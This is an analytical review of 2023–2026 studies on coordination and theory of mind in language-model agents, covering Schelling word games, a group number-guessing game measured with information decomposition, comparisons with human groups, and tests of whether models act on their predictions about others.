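The study ends with maps of 65 real searches for missing hikers. These are weak evidence about coordination because a lost hiker usually isn't trying to match anyone's guess. Prompting a model to look for salient places improved its predictions by only 11 metres on average. The gain was 170 metres in the 36 cases that GPT-5.5 had labelled focal. But GPT-5.5 could see the hiker's true location when it labelled them, and the prompt will help most when the hiker was found at a salient place.

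### When the players know different things

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a Google study from July, introduces a game called the Epistemic Asymmetry Schelling Task. Two agents with different professions see the same four words in random order and have to choose the same one without communicating. Matching depends on keeping track of who knows what.

In one scenario, a tailor plays with a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The words never change, but what the players know about each other does:

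| What the players know | Right word | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Each knows the other's profession | stitches | It fits both professions and favours neither. |
| The tailor knows the partner is a surgeon, but the surgeon doesn't know the partner is a tailor | scalpel | The surgeon can't tell that "stitches" is shared, so the tailor has to come over to the surgeon's word. |
| Neither knows the other's profession | bicycle | A word tied to a profession is useless if the partner doesn't know that profession. |

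The rule behind all three answers is to use only what both players know. In the first case, they both know both professions; in the second, only that one of them is a surgeon; and in the third, only the list.

This solves much of the problem with copies. If each agent picks the word closest to its own persona, the tailor says "fabric", the surgeon says "scalpel" and they lose, even if both run on the same model. A fixed preference for one word also fails, because the right word changes with the players' knowledge. The first case is the weakest test because both prompts mention both professions, so an agent can find "stitches" by association without considering its partner, as Rocca and colleagues acknowledge.

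The experiment covered 14 models and ten scenarios, with three versions of the prompt. In the first version, the model is asked for just a word. In the second, it is asked to think step by step first, and in the third, to think about what each player knows about the other. Each model played 90 games, for a total of 1,260. The table shows how often both players chose the right word. With random choices, this would happen in 1 of 16 games, or about 6%.

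| Who knows the partner's profession | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Most other models |
|---|---|---|
| Both players | nearly 100% | less than half the time |
| One player | nearly 100% | about 20–30% |
| Neither player | struggled without the prompt about knowledge | about 10–30% with that prompt, almost never without it |

When only one player knew the partner's profession, that player usually caused the failure. The tailor chose "fabric" or "stitches", as though the surgeon knew it was a tailor. In one such game, the tailor wrote in its reasoning trace that the surgeon knew its profession, which contradicted the prompt.

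The main error in the study is that agents treat private knowledge as if their partner also had it. This happens even when neither player knows anything about the other. In one trace, a carpenter chooses "sawdust" because an unknown partner might use "the same logic". But a partner who did use the same logic would choose a word from its own profession. Young children make a similar mistake in the Sally-Anne test when they answer from their own knowledge.

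In some traces, the agent correctly describes who knows what but still picks the wrong word. Researchers call this a gap between literal and functional theory of mind. In other traces, the agent misunderstands the goal, for example by trying to be original when the aim is to say the same thing as the others.

Rocca's prompt about knowledge helped in the third case, whereas extra reasoning effort didn't help the models tested by Aharon and colleagues. These findings are compatible because Rocca's prompt points the agent to the information that solves the problem, as well as asking for more thought. An agent that gets the right word only with this prompt can use the information but doesn't look for it unprompted.

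### How far can the results be trusted?

The result for Gemini 3.1 Pro with one informed player is strong. When the words stayed the same and only the sentences about knowledge changed, the model switched from the shared word to the partner's word almost every time, so it must have used those sentences in some way. Most of the other comparisons provide weaker evidence.

With only ten scenarios, each combination of model, prompt and state of knowledge covers ten games, and a model that succeeds in three of them could have a true success rate anywhere between about 7% and 65%. Two of the scenarios are also nearly the same. Both feature a tailor and a surgeon with the words "fabric" and "scalpel", and the shared word is "stitches" in one and "stitch" in the other.

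The choice of models is also lopsided. Ten of the 14 come from Google, and three of the other four date from 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the only frontier model, and most of the rest are small. Rocca and colleagues conclude that only "frontier models" succeed, but they tested only one. The results may apply more to small models than to language models in general.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, played better than any other model, and annotated the reasoning traces. Writing the scenarios could have given it an advantage, because the shared words are the ones it associates with both professions. Some are close to puns, such as "root" for a botanist and a web developer, "school" for a marine biologist and a maths teacher, and "hammer" for a carpenter and a pianist. A small model that doesn't think of the hammers inside a piano will fail that scenario for reasons unrelated to theory of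 mind. This matters most when both players know each other's profession, and unexpected associations were a common cause of failure in that condition.

The annotation affects the findings about errors but not the success rates, since a program can check whether two words match. Rocca and colleagues looked through the annotations and considered them reliable, but they didn't measure how often Gemini agreed with human annotators. The wrong choices themselves ("fabric" when the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor) give some independent support to the claim that models treat private knowledge as shared, but the exact frequency of each type of error depends on Gemini's judgement.

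It is also debatable whether "bicycle" is the right answer when neither player knows anything. It is the odd one out, but "stitches" also stands out because it is the only word that goes with two of the others. Two agents that both choose "stitches" win the game under the rules in their prompt, yet Rocca and colleagues count this as accidental. The study had no human players for comparison, and the people in Nottingham did not always choose the odd one out. They did so among the years, but preferred Florida to Ontario and money to nothing. If people prefer "stitches", some of the failures in this part of the study would count as successes.

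Finally, every pair consisted of two copies of the same model. The different personas prevent the simplest kind of matching by similarity, but copies may still share an idea of what counts as neutral or typical. Two Gemini agents might agree on "bicycle" where a Gemini agent and a Claude agent would not. Rocca and colleagues plan to test mixed pairs, which shouldn't require new games for the models already tested. The players choose independently and their prompts don't mention the partner's model, so a tailor's recorded choice from one model can be scored against a surgeon's recorded choice from another.

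## Can a group of agents be shown to be more than the sum of its members?

In the guessing game that Riedl presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, copies of one model usually lose if they all answer alike. Ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many others there are. The only feedback they get is whether the last total was too high or too low.

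### Why identical agents get stuck

Suppose the target is 153, and all ten agents always guess the midpoint of the range that is still open to them, rounded down.

| Round | Each agent's guess | Total | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 250 | too high |
| 2 | 12 | 120 | too low |
| 3 | 18 | 180 | too high |
| 4 | 15 | 150 | too low |
| 5 | 16 | 160 | too high |

Ten agents who all guess the same whole number can't reach a total of 153, because 15 each is too low and 16 each is too high. The group would win if seven agents guessed 15 and three guessed 16, but they all get the same feedback, so no agent has a reason to be one of the three.

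A single player who controlled the total wouldn't have this problem, because the total lies between 0 and 500 and repeated halving finds any whole number in that range within nine guesses. So the group has no advantage over one agent in this game. Here, "more than the sum" means only that the agents' guesses predict the group's future better when taken together than when taken one at a time.

### Information that only a pair carries

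Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two quantities *X* and *Y*, it is

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ *p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*)) ]

where the sum runs over all combinations of values, and the result is in bits. Let *X* be whether an agent guesses high or low, and *Y* whether the group's next total is too high or too low, with all of these equally likely. If *X* always predicts *Y* correctly, the mutual information is 1 bit. If it does so 75% of the time, the figure is only 0.19 bits, and if the two are unrelated, it is 0.

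With two sources of information, it also matters how they share it. Two coins are enough to show the possibilities.

| What someone wants to predict | Bits from coin 1 | Bits from coin 2 | Bits from both | Type of information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The side showing, when both coins always land the same way | 1 | 1 | 1 | redundant |
| The side that coin 1 shows, when the coins are independent | 1 | 0 | 1 | unique to coin 1 |
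| Whether two independent coins show different sides | 0 | 0 | 1 | synergistic |

The last row is the exclusive-or function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Knowing one coin's result doesn't help predict whether the two differ, but knowing both gives the answer. Yet the coins don't influence each other, and two people could toss them in separate rooms. Synergy describes how the target depends on its sources, so finding it doesn't show that the sources interact.

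Most real cases are mixtures. In an information decomposition, the total splits into four parts:

*I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) = Red + Un₁ + Un₂ + Syn

Each source alone carries the redundant part plus its own unique part, so *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) = Red + Un₁, and likewise for *X*₂. That gives three equations for four unknowns. Researchers therefore have to choose a definition of redundancy, and synergy follows from it:

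Syn = *I*(*X*₁, *X*₂; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₁; *Y*) − *I*(*X*₂; *Y*) + Red

Redundancy has several definitions. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, acknowledge that some of the requirements proposed for these definitions are incompatible and that no definition is best for every purpose. The guessing-game study mainly uses the original one from 2010. As a check, it also uses a simpler one, which sets redundancy to the smaller of the two sources' individual contributions. Riedl calls this check conservative because it tends to overestimate redundancy. But in the equation above, each extra bit of redundancy adds a bit of synergy, so overestimating redundancy also overestimates synergy and makes the check more lenient.

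### Three measures of a group

Riedl first converts each guess into its difference from an equal share of the target. With a target of 153, an equal share is 15.3, so a guess of 16 becomes +0.7. The sum of these differences is the group's error, *V*. Riedl then reduces each quantity to two categories, high and low, because the games are too short for finer categories.

The first measure is pairwise synergy, which Riedl calls emergence capacity. For agents *i* and *j*, it is the synergistic part of the information that their current guesses carry about both of their next guesses:

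*I*(*X*ᵢ,ₜ, *X*ⱼ,ₜ; (*X*ᵢ,ₜ₊₁, *X*ⱼ,ₜ₊₁)) = Unᵢ + Unⱼ + Red + Syn

A group's score is the median of Syn over all 45 pairs.

A serious weakness of this measure is that it can be positive even when two agents ignore each other. Suppose each agent is equally likely to start high or low, then stays where it is 90% of the time in every round and otherwise switches. Each agent's current guess then gives 0.53 bits of information about the pair's next guesses, and the two together give 1.06 bits. Under both of Riedl's definitions, the redundancy is 0.53 bits, although the agents' guesses are independent. The synergy is therefore 1.06 − 0.53 − 0.53 + 0.53 = 0.53 bits. A positive score is weak evidence of coordination unless the comparison data preserve each agent's individual habits.

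The second measure, the practical criterion, subtracts the parts from the whole:

*S* = *I*(*V*ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁) − Σₖ *I*(*X*ₖ,ₜ; *V*ₜ₊₁)

The score *S* is positive if the group's current error predicts its next error better than the agents' separate predictions added together. Redundancy between agents lowers the score sharply. If ten agents all alternate between high and low guesses at the same time, the group's error predicts the next one perfectly, but so does each agent's guess, and *S* = 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score therefore doesn't rule out synergy, because redundancy can outweigh it.

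The third measure uses groups of three agents. *I*₃ is the information that three agents' current guesses carry about the group's next error, and *G*₃ is what the trio adds to its most informative pair:

*I*₃ = *I*((*X*ᵢ,ₜ, *X*ⱼ,ₜ, *X*ₖ,ₜ); *V*ₜ₊₁)

*G*₃ = *I*₃ − max(*I*ᵢⱼ, *I*ᵢₖ, *I*ⱼₖ)

Here *I*ᵢⱼ is the same quantity for agents *i* and *j* alone. A positive *G*₃ means that the trio carries more information than any pair within it. *G*₃ isn't a pure measure of synergy, because the third agent may just add unique information. Adding an agent can't reduce the true information, so *G*₃ can fall below zero only through estimation error.

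### What shuffling can rule out

Unrelated guesses can look related when a game is short. The pairwise measure sorts consecutive rounds into 16 combinations of high and low, but almost a quarter of the games end before round ten. Some combinations will occur more often than others by chance, and the formula counts this as information. Riedl therefore compares every score with scores from shuffled baselines, which contain the same guesses rearranged.

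Here is an invented game in which two agents always compensate for each other:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real guesses of A / B | 10 / 20 | 14 / 16 | 10 / 20 | 14 / 16 |
| Real total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Agents shuffled (swapped in rounds 2 and 4) | 10 / 20 | 16 / 14 | 10 / 20 | 16 / 14 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Time shifted (B moved by one round) | 10 / 16 | 14 / 20 | 10 / 16 | 14 / 20 |
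| Total | 26 | 34 | 26 | 34 |

Shuffling the agents within a round leaves every total unchanged but changes who made which guess. If the real score is higher than the shuffled ones, the score depends on particular agents having particular habits. Shifting one agent of a pair in time preserves both agents' habits but breaks the alignment between their guesses, so if the real score is higher than the shifted ones, individual habits can't be the whole explanation.

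Riedl's main text describes a time baseline of this second kind, but the appendix describes a different one, which cuts the game into short blocks of rounds and rearranges the blocks in the same way for all agents. This disrupts each agent's own pattern over time instead of the alignment between agents within each round. Against that baseline, the two agents that ignore each other and only occasionally switch would tend to show synergy, because rearranging the blocks breaks up each agent's runs of high and low guesses. The choice of baseline therefore affects whether the pairwise results are evidence of coordination.

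Riedl takes two further precautions: removing each agent's linear trend over time, and subtracting the behaviour of simulated agents that search by halving and ignore everyone else. The practical criterion stays above its baseline with either precaution. However, the simulated agents follow a deterministic rule and move in lockstep, while real agents at a temperature of 1 vary at random. A harder test would compare the real agents with independent searchers that have some random variation, because those searchers would differ from each other without coordinating.

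Two other studies show why the baseline needs this much attention. *Hidden Coalitions in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) warns that mutual information can't distinguish direct interaction from a common input or from structure created by the prompt. In the guessing game, the agents influence each other only through feedback that all of them receive, so the common input is also the only channel for interaction. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (2026) shows that a shuffled baseline can't be assumed to have zero synergy. It measured how well pairs of texts predict a third and found more synergy in shuffled pairs (0.51 bits per token) than in real ones (0.32). Shuffling had removed nearly all the information that each text carried alone, so the formula counted what was left as synergy.

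### The three prompts

The main experiment tested 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. All three prompts recommend guessing the midpoint. The persona prompt also gives each agent a different persona from a set of 20. The theory-of-mind prompt includes the personas and also tells each agent to think about the others' guesses and roles and to complement them.

| GPT-4.1 groups | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind |
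|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with significant pairwise synergy | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Pairwise synergy with three categories, *p*-value | 0.0004 | 0.000003 | 0.991 |
| Practical criterion, *p*-value | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Practical criterion with three categories, *p*-value | 0.00003 | 0.001 | 0.009 |

The *p*-values come from tests of whether the groups' scores tend to exceed their baselines. On both measures, the evidence for synergy is weakest with the theory-of-mind prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the study's project page, where Riedl writes that this prompt produces strong and sustained emergence capacity and that both measures are significantly higher with it.

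The theory-of-mind prompt did raise *I*₃, meaning that the groups' next error was more predictable from three agents' current guesses than with either of the other prompts. Riedl and Rosas describe this as a shift from a chaotic state into a stable one. But *G*₃ was lower than with the plain prompt. For any trio, *I*₃ is the best pair's information plus *G*₃, so the increase must come mainly from information that pairs already carry. The prompt seems to have made the groups more predictable without making larger combinations of agents more informative.

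A group can also be predictable without coordinating well. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B agents mostly failed at the game because they kept swinging between too high and too low. Such swings can be predictable, and 15.8% of these groups had a significant *I*₃, compared with 2% of the GPT-4.1 groups.

The best evidence for the theory-of-mind prompt concerns differences between agents. Riedl tested whether some agents consistently guessed higher than others and whether some changed their guesses faster. More groups showed such differences with personas than without, and more still with the theory-of-mind prompt. It didn't seem to matter which personas a group had, since none of the 20 had a detectable effect on success.

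Agents can also come to behave differently without being instructed to. In the other four models, between 64% and 89% of groups showed significant differences between agents even with the plain prompt, where all ten agents start identical. A likely reason is that random variation leads to different early guesses, which then appear in each agent's history and anchor its later guesses. An agent that stays close to its last guess will look as though it has a role, whether or not that role fits with the other agents' roles.

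### How hundreds of weak results make a strong one

On the practical criterion, about 3.5% of the GPT-4.1 groups (21 of 600) had individually significant scores, fewer than the 5% (30 groups) expected by chance at a threshold of 0.05. Yet the pooled test gave a *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶.

Both figures can be right, because Fisher's method for pooling results ignores the threshold and adds up the logarithms of all the *p*-values:

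χ² = −2 Σ ln *p*ᵢ

If 600 groups each had a *p*-value of 0.25, none of them would be significant alone, but the pooled *p*-value would be about 10⁻¹⁷. By contrast, 21 very good groups wouldn't be enough. Suppose each of them beat all 200 of its shuffled copies, for a *p*-value of about 0.005, while the other 579 were spread evenly between 0.05 and 1. The pooled *p*-value would then be about 0.5. So the result has to come from a small shift across a large share of the groups. (There is one exception. If the calculation gives a group that beats all its shuffles a *p*-value of exactly zero, the logarithm is infinite, and a single such group decides the pooled result.)

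The share of significant groups matters little. It was nearly the same for the Llama 3.1 8B groups, at 3.3%, but their pooled *p*-value was 1. Most of these groups must have scored lower than their shuffled copies, as expected from agents that swing together, because the practical criterion heavily penalises redundancy.

The pooled result for GPT-4.1 therefore supports a claim about the average group, but the test can't show which groups are coordinating. Pooling also can't show what caused a small shift. The cause could be weak coordination in most groups, or a baseline that differs slightly from the real data for some unrelated reason, for example because it breaks up the agents' individual habits.

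The shift is also harder to find early in the game. When Riedl used only the first 15 rounds, the pooled result was still significant overall (*p* = 0.0000027) but not with the persona prompt (*p* = 0.059). When he used only the first ten, it was significant only with the theory-of-mind prompt (*p* = 0.028). This is one of the few comparisons in which that prompt does better than the others on synergy, though ten rounds provide very little data.

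### Did synergy help the groups win?

The three prompts led to similar success rates with GPT-4.1, and the differences weren't significant. Even if the theory-of-mind prompt turns the agents into a coordinated team, it doesn't noticeably raise their success rate.

In Riedl's regression on the first ten rounds, neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success on its own, but the combination did (*p* = 0.014). This fits the idea that a team needs both a common direction and different contributions. The result is a correlation, because the experiment randomised the prompts and not the amount of synergy.

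A mediation analysis then estimated that the theory-of-mind prompt raised success by 3.4 percentage points through increased synergy, with a confidence interval from just below 0 to 7 and *p* = 0.053. The main text calls this result marginal, while the appendix calls it significant. A more serious problem is that this explanation requires the prompt to increase synergy, yet over whole games fewer groups had significant pairwise synergy with it than with the plain prompt. Synergy may have developed differently in the first ten rounds, but then the estimated benefit depends on where the analysis stops.

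Comparing the other models' success rates under the persona and theory-of-mind prompts isolates the effect of the theory-of-mind instruction more cleanly, because both prompts include personas and only the second adds the instruction.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Theory of mind | Effect of the added instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | −8.5 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | +2 points |
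| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | −4 points |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% | −13 points |

Riedl reports 100 groups per model and prompt, so for the three larger models a difference of less than about 13 points could easily be due to chance. Personas helped Gemini and Qwen3 by more than that. The instruction to think about others didn't clearly help any of the four models, and three of them did worse with it.

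High success also did not go together with a clear sign of emergence. Gemini groups won most often, but their pooled result on the practical criterion was not significant (*p* = 0.66). Llama 8B groups almost always lost, although with every prompt at least 80% of them had agents that differed significantly from one another. For most targets, agents need to guess different numbers, but those numbers must also add up to the target.

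### Qwen3's loops

No measure of synergy would have revealed Qwen3's endless loops of deliberation. They began as soon as the feedback no longer made sense as a response to one player's guesses, for example when 8 had been too low and 9 too high. Some agents reread the instructions repeatedly, looking for a whole number between the two. They treated the feedback as if it were about their own guess alone, and missed that the total can change because other players change their guesses.

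Others noticed this and still got stuck. One agent observed that the other guesses might be changing but that it had no information about them. Another concluded that it had to assume the others were constant, because the prompt recommended a binary search. A third added its own guess of 9 to an assumed 8 from the others to get 17, as if the other nine agents were a single player. Riedl calls this "paralysis under coordination ambiguity" and argues that the agents got stuck because they had no way to resolve the uncertainty and no rule for when to stop, rather than because they reasoned badly. They often correctly recognised that the group was oscillating.

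The prompt is partly responsible for the loop, because an agent can't always guess the midpoint and also move away from it to complement the group. Riedl added a line telling Qwen3 agents to repeat their last guess if they had reconsidered it more than once. That line stops the loop, but it also makes the game easier, because it helps a group when some members keep the same guess. Qwen3's success rates therefore aren't strictly comparable with the other models'.

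### What the theory-of-mind prompt can show

Riedl varied the prompt and compared 200 groups with each version, so the results show that the prompt caused GPT-4.1 groups to behave differently. It is less clear what kind of change this was. The added text asks agents to think step by step, predict what others will do, attend to their roles and make complementary guesses. Any one of these requests could have made the agents differ more from one another. An instruction to pick a fixed distance from the midpoint and stick to it might do the same without mentioning other players. No group received the added text without personas.

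In their reasoning traces, the agents often discuss each other, but this doesn't always affect their guesses. One agent considered that some players might choose 4 or 5 and others 7 or 8, then chose 6, the midpoint it would have picked anyway. Another expected its companions to guess 8 and 10, so it stayed in the middle, but if all ten agents reasoned that way, none would guess 8 or 10. In a better example, an agent rounded its guess down because others might round theirs up, so its expectation about them changed what it did.

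Even in that case, the agent predicted a number without needing to attribute a belief to anyone. It never sees what another agent does, and all agents get the same feedback, so nobody holds a false belief that the others could detect. An agent can do well in the guessing game by assuming that the others are roughly like itself and then shifting its own guess slightly up or down. In Rocca's word game, by contrast, the tailor and surgeon had to keep track of who knew what. Riedl doesn't attribute human-like cognition to the agents, though the name of the prompt makes readers more likely to do so.

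### People playing the same game

*High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares models with people at the same task. Goldstone helped develop the game, and the human results come from an experiment published in 2011. Groups of 2 to 17 players had 15 rounds to reach a number between 51 and 100. In half the games, the feedback also included the size of the error. The study tests how agents play but doesn't measure synergy, so it doesn't replicate Riedl's information measures.

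The table shows the share of games solved by people and by two models that reasoned step by step.

| Group size and feedback | People | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 players, direction only | 86% | 100% | 89% |
| 4–7 players, direction only | 48% | 100% | 56% |
| 10–17 players, direction only | 35% | 45% | 10% |
| 2–3 players, size of error | 98% | 98% | 77% |
| 4–7 players, size of error | 64% | 80% | 12% |
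| 10–17 players, size of error | 50% | 30% | 0% |

Maini and colleagues conclude that groups of models generally do worse than groups of people, especially when the groups are large and the feedback is more detailed. This holds for most of the models they tested, but DeepSeek-V3 matched or beat people in five of the six rows. With directional feedback, which Riedl's agents also get, large groups of people solved only 7 of 20 games. Riedl's statement that human groups reliably solve this task is therefore too strong for groups of this size, at least within 15 rounds.

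People and models also play differently. When people know the size of the error, they correct about 77% of it on average, while models correct about 139%. A group of people that is 20 too high typically ends up about 5 too high in the next round, whereas a group of models ends up about 8 too low and has to raise its guesses again. People also change their guesses less and less as the group gets closer. In large groups with this feedback, 19% of human players kept the same guess for an entire game, which no model player ever did. Human groups therefore had fewer players to coordinate.

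This is consistent with Riedl's finding that agents differ in stable ways, since an agent can guess higher than the others on average and still change its number every round. But it suggests that the roles Riedl detected are weaker than the ones people adopt, because the most useful role in this game may be to do nothing.

Maini and colleagues also tried an instruction similar to Riedl's. It advised agents to develop a consistent role unique in the group, and to react less if the others seemed to react too much. The agents also learned the group's total. In groups of two or three, this made the models take more rounds in five of six comparisons. With directional feedback, for example, DeepSeek-V3 took 9.6 rounds instead of 7.6. Mixing different models in one group didn't help either, even though their guesses became more varied.

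Training had a clearer effect than instructions. Maini and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen2.5 14B, by rewarding it for keeping its guess when it gave a coherent reason in terms of the group. The original model almost never kept a guess, and the final version almost always did, but the versions in between often solved the most games. A group overshoots the target when every member changes its guess and makes no progress when none does.

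## Do agents act on what they can say about others' beliefs?

Agents in Riedl's guessing game sometimes wrote about what the others might do and then picked the number they would have picked anyway. To find out how common this is, researchers have to measure what a model can say about another agent separately from what it does with that knowledge, but for several years most studies measured only what models could say.

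### The dispute over written tests

In 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 and similar models passed false-belief tests written for children, although nobody had trained them to do so. He proposed that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language. Summarising the early results, Li and colleagues wrote that the leading models had pass rates of more than 90% and that GPT-4 performed about as well as a nine-year-old.

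Critics objected that stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate are all over the internet, along with their answers. Tomer Ullman and others then showed that small changes to the stories sharply lowered the models' scores. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of making the two cupboards' doors transparent. Maxi can then see where the chocolate is when he comes home, so the right answer changes, but the story still looks like the familiar test. A typical mistake is to say that a character has a false belief when the belief is true.

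Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison of models and people by Strachan and colleagues as evidence that models perform on a par with humans on several tests. Other researchers wrote new stories to rule out data leakage, and some of these were much harder. On ExploreToM, which searches for difficult stories automatically, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored only slightly above chance. Further training on such stories raised accuracy by about 27 percentage points, so the task isn't beyond this kind of model.

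Ullman's alterations affect newer models less. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new stories written on his principles, since the published ones may now be in the training data. Reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering, handled changes to the story and the prompt more consistently than other models. The models included GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude. Claude was the most informative because it was the only one whose reasoning the researchers could switch off entirely, so they could compare the same model with and without it. De Haan and colleagues think reasoning helps these models find the right solution more reliably, and see little sign of a new way of thinking about minds.

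More reasoning doesn't always help, though. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a 2026 comparison on three other benchmarks in which accuracy tended to fall as the reasoning got longer. In October 2026 they concluded that frontier models match people on static tests, but that small changes can still cause errors and success on these tests doesn't reliably carry over to behaviour.

### Questions in the middle of a game

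Li and colleagues were among the first to ask agents about beliefs while they carried out another task. Their three agents had 30 rounds to defuse five bombs. Two of the bombs required one cut, two required two, and one required three. Each correct cut earned 10 points, so the maximum score was 90. Each agent carried wire cutters in only two of the three colours, and its prompt contained only the last two rounds of play.

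In one condition, GPT-4 agents also kept notes, which they updated after each observation. The notes listed the map, the bombs found so far and their colours, everyone's location and tools, and the actions the agent could take. The program included the notes in the agent's next prompt.

Each team played three games. For comparison, Li and colleagues also ran agents trained on the task for 45 million steps of reinforcement learning, a central planner that shared all information perfectly, and agents that acted at random.

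| Team | Score (of 90) | Rounds needed | Valid actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 43 | 30.0 (never finished) | 62.5% |
| GPT-4 | 90 | 28.3 | 71.8% |
| GPT-4 with notes | 90 | 12.3 | 86.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 90 | 11.0 | – |
| Central planner | 90 | 6.0 | – |
| Random actions | 38 | 30.0 | – |

Besides first-order questions about teammates, the program asked introspection questions about what an agent knew itself, such as the colours of Bomb 3. The second-order questions were about whether a teammate was aware of what the agent knew. These are the shares of correct answers:

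| Type of question | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection | 79.0% | 80.0% | 97.2% |
| First-order | 41.9% | 60.0% | 80.1% |
| Second-order | 11.6% | 64.3% | 69.4% |

In their abstract, Li and colleagues report evidence of emergent collaboration and high-order theory of mind. In their discussion, they are more cautious and call the models' theory of mind "still limited", which fits the tables better.

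The reduction of 16 rounds is probably real despite the small number of games, because games within a condition typically differed by only two or three rounds. The accuracy figures are less reliable, because they come from the same few games and one overlooked message can make several answers wrong.

They also contain two oddities. GPT-3.5 scored 11.6%, while random guessing would score about 50% on these yes-or-no questions, so it must have leaned heavily towards the wrong answer. And GPT-4 without notes did slightly better on second-order questions than on first-order ones, which should be easier. Both could happen if each model tended to give one answer and "yes" was right more often for one kind of question than the other. Messages went to the whole team, so "yes" may often have been right.

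Some questions also had no clear answer. In one game, Alpha announced that it was moving to Room 8, which it couldn't reach. The question was whether Charlie was aware that Alpha knew what was in Room 8. Alpha didn't know, but Charlie might have believed the announcement, or might have noticed from Alpha's location that it never arrived. The human annotators' reference answer covers all of this but switches from Room 8 to Room 5 halfway through. GPT-4 replied that Charlie wasn't explicitly aware but might assume that Alpha would find out eventually. Whether this is correct is a matter of opinion, and the annotators discussed such cases with each other, so their judgements weren't independent.

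The biggest problem for the claim about theory of mind is that the notes recorded what the agent knew about the task but not what its teammates knew. An agent that can remember only two rounds forgets the map and the bombs, and the notes supply that information. This is enough to explain why invalid actions fell by half and why the number of rounds fell with them. Introspection accuracy, which has nothing to do with other minds, rose by 17 points. First-order accuracy rose by 20 points, but to judge whether Charlie knows what is in Room 5, an agent has to remember whether Charlie has been there. Second-order accuracy rose by only five points.

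Li and colleagues found that the notes improved both the agents' answers about others' beliefs and their play, but did not show that the better answers led to the better play. They suggest adding teammates' beliefs to the notes in future work. Comparing those notes with the original ones would show whether tracking teammates' beliefs makes the team faster.

The evidence for emergent teamwork is also weak. Alpha assigned tasks to the others without being told to lead, but all three agents ran on the same model, so Alpha's name, which commonly refers to the leader of a group, may have contributed.

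### Predicting the partner and still losing

Van Duijn's complaint that test scores don't carry over to behaviour goes back to Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), who argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks for language models are broken. In the studies that found human-level performance, including those by Kosinski and by Strachan and colleagues, the model answered questions about situations it had no part in. Psychologists can test people this way because people normally act on their predictions of what others will do. Researchers have to test whether language models do the same, rather than assume it.

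Riemer and colleagues therefore distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict the behaviour of others, from functional theory of mind, the ability to respond rationally to that behaviour in the course of an interaction. They define a measure for each. The literal measure is an error:

*L* = *D*(*φ*(*a*₁, …, *a*_T), *φ*(*â*₁, …, *â*_T))

Here *a*₁ to *a*_T are the partner's actual moves over *T* rounds, and *â*₁ to *â*_T are the predicted ones. The function *φ* can translate moves into something more abstract, such as goals or beliefs, and *D* measures how far apart the two results are. In the experiments, *φ* leaves the moves unchanged, and *D* is the share of wrong predictions.

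The functional measure is regret, which is the reward an agent misses by not playing the best possible strategy against this particular partner:

Δ = Σₜ (*r*ₜ\* − *r*ₜ)

In round *t*, *r*ₜ is the agent's reward and *r*ₜ\* is what the best strategy would have earned. Riemer and colleagues also calculate the regret the agent would have if it always played the best reply to its own predictions. If its actual regret is much higher, the agent isn't using what it can predict.

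For example, an agent might play 100 rounds of Rock, Paper, Scissors against a partner that always plays Rock. A win earns 1 point, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The best strategy is to play Paper every time, which earns 100 points. An agent that picks its moves uniformly at random wins, draws and loses about equally often, so it earns about 0 points. That is about 100 points less than the best strategy, a regret of about 1 point per round.

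Llama 2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted its partner's move correctly 96.8% of the time. If it had played the best reply to each prediction, it would have won about 97 of the 100 rounds and drawn or lost the other three. That would have earned it about 95 points, but it earned about 3.

The table shows the results against partners that repeat one randomly chosen move. The counting program is a simple learner that keeps track of what has happened so far.

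| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round if it used them | Actual regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |

The reasoning model in the last row, from 2025, played slightly better than the counting program but predicted its partner's moves far less accurately. Riemer and colleagues take this as further evidence that neither ability implies the other.

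It could also mean that the prediction test underestimates the model. To lose only 0.07 points per round, the model must have noticed what its partner was doing. But against a partner that responded to its moves tit-for-tat, its regret in Rock, Paper, Scissors rose to 0.91, almost as bad as random play.

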